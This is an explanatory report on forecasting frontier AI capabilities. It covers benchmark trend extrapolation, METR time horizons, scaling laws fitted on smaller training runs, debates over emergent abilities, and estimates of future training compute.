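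Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single line did best, with no sign of acceleration.

WeirdML may be different because developers have not concentrated on that kind of task in reinforcement learning, or the data may be too thin, since they cover only about a year before reasoning models. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis that converts the benchmark into METR-style horizons, also finds that one curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026, with a doubling about every five months. Its human times are estimates by language models, so the horizon lengths themselves are uncertain, but the steady trend is still some evidence that the acceleration was not universal. The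 three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, the areas where developers have trained their models hardest. A forecaster interested in persuasion or laboratory advice shouldn't assume that those abilities sped up too.

The study could not settle on one growth rate because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the overall best. It compared the curves again after removing each observation in turn, or each tenth of the daily data, and kept any curve that beat the overall best in at least 5% of these reruns. The remaining curves are similar over the years that already have data but diverge later. The reasoning split implies the same growth rate next year as this year, while a hyperbolic curve goes to infinity.

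The winning curve also benefits from some hindsight. Nobody listing candidate curves in mid-2024 would have given reasoning models their own line, because none had been released. The backtest is therefore a better guide to describing the past two years than to how well a forecaster would have handled the change.

Some curves, such as the S-curve, cannot be tested yet. An S-curve would be the natural choice if time horizons eventually level off, as many people expect. But its early part looks like an exponential, and METR points out that small differences in the data can then lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR uses an exponential, which fit its data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve.

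### What a doubling time does to a forecast

In late November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is 5 × 2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup> hours. The end of 2026 is 13.2 months after the release.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's rounded figure for 2019 to 2025 | 18 hours |
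| 4 months | Close to METR's trend since 2023, new tasks | 49 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's trend since 2024, old tasks | 64 hours |
| 2.9 months | METR's trend since 2024, new tasks | 117 hours |

Estimates of the rate of progress vary even when they come from the same organisation and the same kind of test. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time of models' time horizons fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The revision lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones, which made the trend steeper. The choice of start date changes the estimate even more. On the new tasks, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024.

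The starting point is uncertain too. On the new tasks, METR put Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to over 12. With a 4-month doubling, the ends of that interval grow to 28 and 120 hours. Starting from the fitted line, which averages over many models, is safer than starting from the latest model's score.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in a forecast she published in January 2026. Her median forecast for the longest horizon reported by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. She later explained that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and that she raised this because progress might have sped up. Her median implies a doubling time of 5.8 months, so she gave most of the weight to the long-run trend.

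By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put the newer model's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The fastest trend in the table gives a similar figure.

This correction was probably too large. Going from 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months means doubling every two months, which is faster than any of METR's fitted trends. The 12-hour figure was also very imprecise. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 forum post about the trend, noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on the same straight line as earlier models', so much of the jump at 50% may have been noise.

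METR's November 2026 update estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the time horizon has doubled three times since Opus 4.5 in less than a year, taking at most four months per doubling on average. It is also at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her March guess. The comparison is rough, because the new suite has different tasks and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. But the 7-month doubling trend, which many people were still quoting in early 2026, is clearly too slow for this period.

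### The same exercise on the index

Cotra also forecast the ECI. The top score was 154, set by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra predicted 169 for the end of 2026, about one year's growth. Counting growth from Gemini 3 Pro's release instead of from January would have given 171.

Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. This was five points above Cotra's median, with seven weeks of the year left. It was also six points, or about five months of progress, above the line Epoch AI had projected two months earlier, and at the top of the 90% interval. A single result that high proves little, since one in twenty should land above the interval. However, Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, from another company, joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. That makes a fluke in one model's score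 a less likely explanation.

Forecasting the index is complicated because, unlike scores on a fixed test, its old scores change whenever Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks and refits the whole index. In December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 is ahead, at 153.3 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from the 166 that Lee reported to 169 in the November newsletter, perhaps for the same reason.

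Shifts of one to three points are too small to correct a forecast that was five points too low, but they could easily determine whether a close forecast counts as right. A prediction is easier to check if the forecaster saves a copy of the data and says whether the original or the refitted scores will count. Adding a prediction about a fixed benchmark also helps. Cotra added one, noting that 169 corresponded to about 85% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. Her own guess was nearer 80%, because she expected progress to slow near the top.

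### Which inputs predict best?

Forecasters can use inputs other than a model's release date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the MATS training programme, compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Two predicted a benchmark score directly, one from the release date and the other from the compute used in pretraining. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it to a benchmark score with an S-curve.

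One of these general measures was the model's Elo rating, a chess-style rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The other was the first principal component, the single number that best summarises a model's scores across many benchmarks. The backtest trained each method on older models and tested it on the best of the newer ones. These are the typical errors in percentage points (root mean square, which penalises large misses):

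| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the benchmark summary | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The date was a better predictor than compute on both indirect routes, although time doesn't itself improve a model. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects both growing compute and better methods. For their real forecasts they used the second-best route, from date to Elo rating, because both figures are public for most frontier models.

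In February 2025 they applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. They forecast that by early 2026 models would solve about 55% of the problems with low elicitation (a simple agent with two command shells and a file editor) and about 85% with high elicitation (the best set-up on the public leaderboard). The abstract gives 54% and 87%. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% in the simple agent and 62% in the best public one.

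The higher forecast was a few points too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and other leading models were close to that at the turn of the year. The lower forecast was far too low. Opus 4.5 solved about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, which gives all models the same minimal tools.

By then, developers had trained their models to use tools and work through long tasks, so the models needed less help from the code around them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models could make their forecasts too conservative, and they were right about the simple agent. Anyone who had used the lower figure as a cautious planning assumption would have badly underestimated what an unskilled user could get from a model with basic tools.

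### When extrapolation breaks

Extrapolations are least accurate when training methods change. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models was at about 134 in mid-December 2024, and the top of its 90% interval was 139. OpenAI's o1 came out that week and scored 142.7. At the same slope, the line would reach only about 146 in November 2026, a level that OpenAI's o3 passed in April 2025.

Scores on single benchmarks can jump even more. Cotra registered predictions for 2025 on 13 December 2024, when the best score on FrontierMath was about 2%. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, which multiplied the odds of success by fifteen. But Cotra's predictions for the year were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, so forecasters do not always expect too little.

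The next change could be a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to the 7-month doubling in 2026 or 2027. It argues that horizons doubled so quickly in 2024 and 2025 because developers were rapidly increasing reinforcement learning from a small base, and that they can't keep increasing it as quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their compute. This explanation is plausible, but the ECI was above its trend in November 2026, so any slowdown had not yet appeared in that measure.

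Saturation makes forecasting harder even before scores reach a benchmark's maximum. Near the top, log-odds magnify small errors. Going from 97% to 98% raises the log-odds by 0.42, slightly more than going from 50% to 60%, so a few wrongly marked answers can distort the fitted line. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100%, as Pimpale and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified, will also overshoot if the true ceiling is lower.

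Frontier models are also few by definition. METR's trend on its January 2026 tasks is based on 11 record-setting models. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would match experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is of little use for planning, but they didn't know enough to justify a narrower one. Some of their backtests covered only two months and Epoch AI's main test covered six, so these tests provide little evidence about accuracy two years ahead.

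Forecasters can assign a probability to a break in the trend. The ECI data since early 2023 contain one clear break in under four years. On that record alone, a reasonable starting guess is that the trend has about a one in four chance of changing in any given year, though one event is a very small sample. A forecast for the end of 2027 would then combine the current trend line and its interval with a faster and a slower alternative, each with a stated weight.

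## Predicting a model's abilities from smaller training runs

A trend line through released models leaves out how the next one is made. The developer knows the data, network design and amount of compute, and can train much smaller models to the same recipe before the large run begins. If the small models improve regularly with size, the developer can extrapolate to the large one. Companies do this for engineering reasons as much as for safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), extensive tuning isn't feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's, so the company built training methods that behave predictably across scales and tested them on small models.

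### Fitting a scaling law to the loss

Loss, a model's average error at predicting text, is the quantity that changes most regularly with size. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss at that position is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 3.00 when *p* is 5%. The model's loss is the average over many positions, and lower is better.

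A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of the small models. OpenAI used

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the fitted constants. Since *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can always tell what word comes next.

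Suppose a developer trains three models with 1/10,000, 1/1,000 and 1/100 of the compute planned for the large run, and their losses are 2.46, 2.20 and 1.99 (invented figures). The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.26 and the second by 0.21, about four fifths as much. Under the formula, each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above *c*, so the drops keep shrinking by the same factor. The next two should be about 0.17 and 0.14, which gives a predicted loss of 1.68 for the large model. A forecaster who left out *c* and assumed the whole loss falls by a constant percentage would predict about 1.61.

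Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND* for a model with *N* weights and *D* tokens of data. The largest of the Pythia models, an open family that researchers often use for this work, has 12 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 2.16 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The same compute could have trained a bigger model on less data, so a law in *C* alone works only if the developer splits compute between weights and data in a consistent way. Otherwise researchers use a longer formula, *L* = *e* + *a*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *b*/*D*<sup>β</sup>, with separate terms for weights and data.

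### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the best-known test of the method. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

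The company also predicted part of a programming test. HumanEval asks a model to write short Python functions, which a computer then checks. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly follows a power law:

−mean(ln pass rate) = α*C*<sup>−*k*</sup>

Here α and *k* are positive constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The smaller models were trained with up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The published graph shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

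This was an impressive result, but for a narrow target. The method predicted the average logarithm of the pass rates, while people usually quote the ordinary average. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its ordinary average is 45.5%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9.5%. OpenAI also had to restrict the fit to problems that every model used in it could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low pass rates are hard to estimate. It therefore tested the method only on abilities that the small models already had to some degree, although safety teams are often more worried about abilities that small models lack.

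Some task scores didn't follow a simple trend. OpenAI notes that performance on an individual HumanEval problem can get worse as models grow. Another example is Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance on this task fell with size, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. The predictions OpenAI describes also didn't cover the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. OpenAI said it would register predictions for more abilities before later large training runs.

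### Why the loss is easier to predict than abilities

Pretraining directly reduces the loss, which is averaged over so many tokens that most of the random variation cancels out. A benchmark, by contrast, may have only a few hundred questions, each marked right or wrong. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared the two kinds of measure on models with 153 million to 1.5 billion weights. Scores on individual tasks varied considerably between successive saved versions of the same model, especially for smaller models, while measures based on the probability of the correct text gave smoother trends.

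The loss is also an average over all tokens. Most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with chemistry or hacking, so a model can improve a lot at either without much change in the loss. Loss tracks ability most closely when developers don't change the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small runs can tell developers, cites evidence that models pretrained on the same data have similar abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size and design. A developer who adds a large amount of code to the final run can't rely on predictions from small models trained without it.

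Long tasks add a further difficulty. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then the chance per step raised to the power of 50.

| Success per step | 5-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% |

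When the success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.98, the model goes from almost never finishing the long task to finishing it more than a third of the time. Small errors in a per-step forecast therefore become large errors for the whole task. If a developer predicts 0.98 per step and could be wrong by 0.01 in either direction, the predicted success rate for the whole task ranges from 22% to 61%.

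Real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent with a 90% success rate per step fixes half of its errors, its effective rate rises to 95%, and its chance of finishing a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 8%, even though it makes initial errors just as often. A forecast based on how well the model predicts the next token could easily miss this improvement.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

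In 2022, Wei and colleagues described many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called such abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks among them. If abilities do appear this way, developers cannot predict them from the performance of small models.

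Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the way researchers score the tests. If researchers mark the 50-step task only as pass or fail, the ability seems to appear suddenly, but marking each step separately would show accuracy rising steadily from 0.80 to 0.99. Small tests make the jump look even more sudden, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing every question on a 100-question test.

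Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They examined intermediate versions of models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and replaced right-or-wrong marks with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses this definition along with other replies.

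Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability that jumps on a coarse measure but rises smoothly on a finer one should still count as emergent. Forecasters don't have to settle that question, but they need to know what to measure. If the coarse measure causes the jump, they should track a finer one and work out what it implies for performance on the whole task. If the ability really does appear only below a certain loss, they need to know both that threshold and the next model's loss. The next model's loss is fairly predictable, but nobody knows the threshold until a model has passed it.

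Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's explanation is probably right for many of the reported jumps, but a model can still become dangerous suddenly while its underlying skill grows smoothly. In a computer break-in, for example, the coarse pass-or-fail score is often the one that matters, because a program that is 90% correct may not gain any access.

Letting a model try many times can reveal a rare ability earlier. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass-at-*k*. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pass-at-*k* for the largest Pythia model could be forecast from models trained with less compute. The study used 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems, and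 fitted the same kind of formula as OpenAI, with an added constant for a limit on performance.

On the school problems, forecasts for one attempt and for 100 attempts became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. The error in the logarithm of the pass rate then settled at around 10%, which means a forecast between 47% and 54% for a true pass rate of 50%. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts required models with at least about 1/30 of the target's compute. Schaeffer and Levi's team also tried predicting from the probability that a model assigns to a correct written solution. The constants in that formula stayed stable even when fitted to models trained with 1/100,000 of the target's compute, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall.

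### How wrong answers spoil a multiple-choice forecast

Multiple-choice tests ought to be the easy case, since the model only has to choose among a few options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found out why they are hard to predict. They used five families of open models and twelve benchmarks, and followed the calculation from the model's raw output to its score:

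1. The model gives the text of the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could have written next. Researchers usually work with its logarithm.
2. They remove the logarithm to get the probability itself.
3. They divide this by the total probability of all the options on offer, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. They take the option with the largest share as the model's choice and mark it right or wrong.

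For each question, the team measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step. Removing the logarithm did not change the ranking of the models. After the third step, only 40% of questions were still above 0.75, and marking the answers right or wrong reduced that share further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

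The damage begins at the third step because that is where the wrong answers enter the calculation. If a model gives the correct answer 40% on a four-option question, it will be right if the remaining 60% is spread evenly over the other three, and wrong if all of it is on one of them. A model can even get worse at a question while growing more confident in the correct answer, as in this invented case:

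| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of wrong answer 1 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Probability of wrong answer 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Probability of wrong answer 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Correct answer's share | 40% | 33% |
| Mark | right | wrong |

The probability of the correct answer has risen fivefold, as a scaling law might have predicted, but the model's answer has gone from right to wrong. This is realistic, because larger models tend to give more probability to both the correct and the incorrect options. For a given probability of the correct answer, though, the probability on the incorrect options can differ by several factors of ten.

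These fluctuations need not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a shift between two wrong answers matters only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct one. The Brier score is continuous, but it doesn't solve the problem because it also depends on the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer on every question, but they don't know whether such trends can be extrapolated. A smoother score is therefore not always more predictable, which makes it less likely that better scoring alone would make abilities easy to forecast.

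### Four recent attempts to do better

By mid-2025, scaling laws had a poor record of predicting downstream performance (scores on actual tasks, as opposed to the loss). In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie and colleagues surveyed results from two earlier projects and found no predictable law in most cases. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Some scores rose and then fell, some had no trend and some jumped. A law that worked in one set-up could fail after a change in the training data. Much smaller errors have since been reported for four new methods, each for a different kind of forecast.

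**Predicting the score directly from compute.** Developers have often used two stages, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models. They predict the probability of the correct answer from compute, then convert that probability into a score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, skip the intermediate stage and use

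−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*<sup>α</sup>

where *Q* is the share of questions answered correctly, after a correction for guessing, and *A* and α are fitted for each benchmark. If a model scores 30% and one with ten times the compute scores 45%, then −ln *Q* has fallen from 1.20 to 0.80, or by a third. Two more tenfold increases would give about 59% and 70%.

The Apple team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In a comparison of methods, the direct formula's predictions were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage curves often fitted the small models better but predicted the large ones worse, because errors from the first stage grew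 in the second.

A factor of 6.7 is a short distance to extrapolate, however, and the formula needs scores clearly above chance to work from. Krajewski and colleagues excluded models that scored less than five points above chance because their results were too noisy. The training data also mattered, since models trained only on general web text stayed at chance on programming and mathematics at every level of compute tested.

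**Learning the shape of the curve from other models.** No single formula can describe scores that rise, level off or fall, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to extrapolate them. The network learned from 9,504 curves, one for each of 66 tasks in each of 144 training runs of open models. From a new model's scores in the first 20% of its training run and the probabilities the model gives to a large sample of text, the network predicts the scores over the remaining 80%.

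The network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-curve fitted to the loss. The S-curve did worse even though the researchers gave it the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results, close to the intended share. Given two runs, it picked the one that would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curve. About nine tenths of the improvement came from using a flexible model with access to the earlier scores, and the rest from the text probabilities.

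This method forecasts how a training run will end from how it began, which is a different problem from the one OpenAI addressed. The developer has to start the large run before making the forecast. If the run lasts ten weeks, the forecast comes after two, and the remaining eight still give a safety team useful time to prepare. However, Hu and colleagues tested the method only on tasks where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers.

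**Estimating the best scores after further training.** Most scaling laws describe the pretrained model, but developers and users then train it further. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered results for about 7,000 models after this further training. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, which is close to the best that anyone has achieved. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

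To check whether these limits last, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period, typically three months, and compared them with models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. In a related analysis by model size, the best attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

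This is strong evidence against treating compute as a ceiling on ability. A planner who used the early mathematics results to estimate what a 13-billion-weight model could do would have been wrong by 91 points, with no change in the model's size. The stable results also need care, because the checks used only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached. The checks therefore test whether the limits hold over time, but provide little evidence about larger models.

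A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps when it is shown them. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token. They combine ten such measures, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 candidate measures. They choose among these using results on other tasks or from earlier stages of training.

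Ranking 18 models by the new measures gave an average rank correlation of 0.81 with their true order on hard reasoning tests that had played no part in choosing the measures, where 1 is a perfect match. Ranking by loss on general text gave 0.36. In a separate test, the team followed the pretraining of one open model with 7 billion weights. They used scores from the first 80,000 training steps to predict those at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when they predicted from loss and 5.5 from compute. The new measures gave the most accurate prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks, so their advantage came largely from avoiding the large errors that the other two methods made.

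This method comes closest of the four to addressing the problem OpenAI had to set aside in 2023, because it gives a signal before the model has solved anything. Security experts could write out solutions to hacking exercises and test how closely each new model follows them, but nobody has shown that this would work. Patel and colleagues did not test agents, and their 18-fold extrapolation covers one model on fairly easy multiple-choice questions.

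### From small open models to frontier agents

These studies measured errors of about two percentage points on models much smaller than the ones that worry safety teams. Krajewski and colleagues' largest runs used about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the industry's largest had probably used over 2,500 times as much by 2025. The benchmarks are mostly short questions with known answers, and the studies predict performance only after pretraining or after the modest further training that open models receive.

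Frontier agents undergo extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can change their abilities by far more than the reported errors. The jump in mathematics from 3% to 94% suggests how large the change can be, although better pretraining data may account for some of it. Reinforcement learning would also help explain why Pimpale and colleagues found release dates more useful than pretraining compute in both of their indirect forecasts, since pretraining compute leaves out all later training.

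A model's score also depends on how people use it. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) studied one simple aspect of use, the amount of material in the prompt. They gave versions of two Llama 2 models up to 511 worked examples before each question, and modelled the score as the product of one term for training compute and another for prompt length. The average error was 1.0 percentage points in arithmetic, 3.7 in common-sense reasoning and 0.7 in translation. But Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, scored 26 points higher in common-sense reasoning than the same formula predicted.

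Adding examples to a prompt is a small change compared with giving an agent a web browser, a machine to run programs on, or hours to think. None of the four recent methods includes a variable for any of these. A developer could repeat the small-model experiments for each one, varying the amount of reinforcement learning or thinking time and fitting a curve to the results, but those experiments can't include tools that nobody has built yet.

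Developers may already have better methods than the published ones. In 2023, OpenAI extrapolated performance on selected programming problems over a factor of 1,000 in compute, further than Schaeffer and Levi's team could reliably go with public models two years later. OpenAI had many small models trained with the same recipe as the large one, which outsiders rarely have. A developer's forecast from small runs therefore deserves more weight than an outsider's when it predicts the loss or performance on tasks that the small models can sometimes do. Its forecast of what an agent will do after all its later training would deserve similar weight only if the developer showed that the method had correctly predicted an earlier agent.

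## Estimating the compute that successors will have

To apply a scaling law to a future model, a forecaster needs to know how much training compute it will get. The developer has a plan for this, but outsiders have to estimate it from public facts about chips, power and money. The estimate also matters to people who only extrapolate scores by date, because growth in compute helps drive those trends. A change in that growth would be an early sign that a trend may break.

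### From chips to operations

The compute of a training run is

*C* = *N* × *P* × *U* × *T*

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the peak number of operations each chip can do per second, *U* is the share of that peak the run achieves, and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, at 35% of that peak, for 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The total is about 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly 13 times what GPT-4 probably used.

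These numbers are realistic. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In early 2025 Epoch AI expected developers to train that year's new models on about 100,000 H100s, typically using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per model.

The share of peak speed that a training run achieves is the safest of the four inputs to estimate. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum post that collects figures from large training runs, finds less than a twofold difference over six years. Engineers keep improving the software, but bigger clusters lose more time passing data between chips. The number format can matter more. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so an outsider who doesn't know the format could be off by a factor of two from that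 alone.

If the number of chips is secret, forecasters can estimate compute with the 6*ND* rule, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. They can also work from cost. Anthropic's chief executive put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training cost in the tens of millions of dollars, from which Epoch AI inferred that the model used about twice GPT-4's compute. When nothing else is available, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3 Opus, and labels the result "low-precision". Such an estimate isn't evidence of how scores depend on compute, because it already assumes a relationship between them.

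### What the flagships of 2026 and 2028 might use

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's largest estimate for any model is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, for Grok 4. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. If that trend continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest models of November 2026 would have used 3 to 5.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But there is little recent evidence for the trend, because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes, data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

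Starting from chips gives a lower figure. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW in 2024 and 0.2 GW in 2023. Epoch AI combined this with Nvidia's chip specifications and a guess at OpenAI's mix of chips to estimate that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined peak speed of 1.7 million H100s. Dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill by plausible rental prices gives a similar number.

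OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's power tripled each year while its compute roughly quadrupled, so each gigawatt delivered about a third more compute every year. If that continues, 12 GW would power about 19 million H100-equivalents. The table is based on the assumption that a company uses 15% of its chips for one final training run, which lasts 90 days at 35% of peak speed.

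| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | FLOP, 16-bit | FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 | 255,000 | 0.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 15% of its planned stock at the end of 2027 | 2.9 million | 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 16 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| All of the largest single site expected by January 2028 | 3.7 million | 10 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 20 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

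The first row is a rough estimate for a flagship released in late 2026, and the trend from Grok 4 gives two to eight times as much compute. The 15% is an assumption, and a developer in a hurry could use a larger share or train for longer. But the fivefold trend follows the models with the most compute, which are often not the best ones. A range of 1 to 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP seems fair for late 2026, and about ten times as much is possible in 2028 if the planned sites open on time.

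### Effective compute

Compute is a count of operations, but developers also learn to get more from each one. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists better algorithms, data and training techniques as ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Effective compute accounts for these gains by measuring how much compute a developer using the methods of an earlier reference date would have needed for an equally capable model. If methods double in efficiency every *d* months, a run of *C* operations carried out *m* months after the reference date has an effective compute of *C* × 2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup>.

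| Doubling time of efficiency | Gain per year | Months of better methods equal to ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 17 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 |
| 12 months | 2 times | 40 |

The five-month figure is at the high end of Epoch AI's estimates as of early 2025. If it is right, better methods contribute about as much as the growth in compute.

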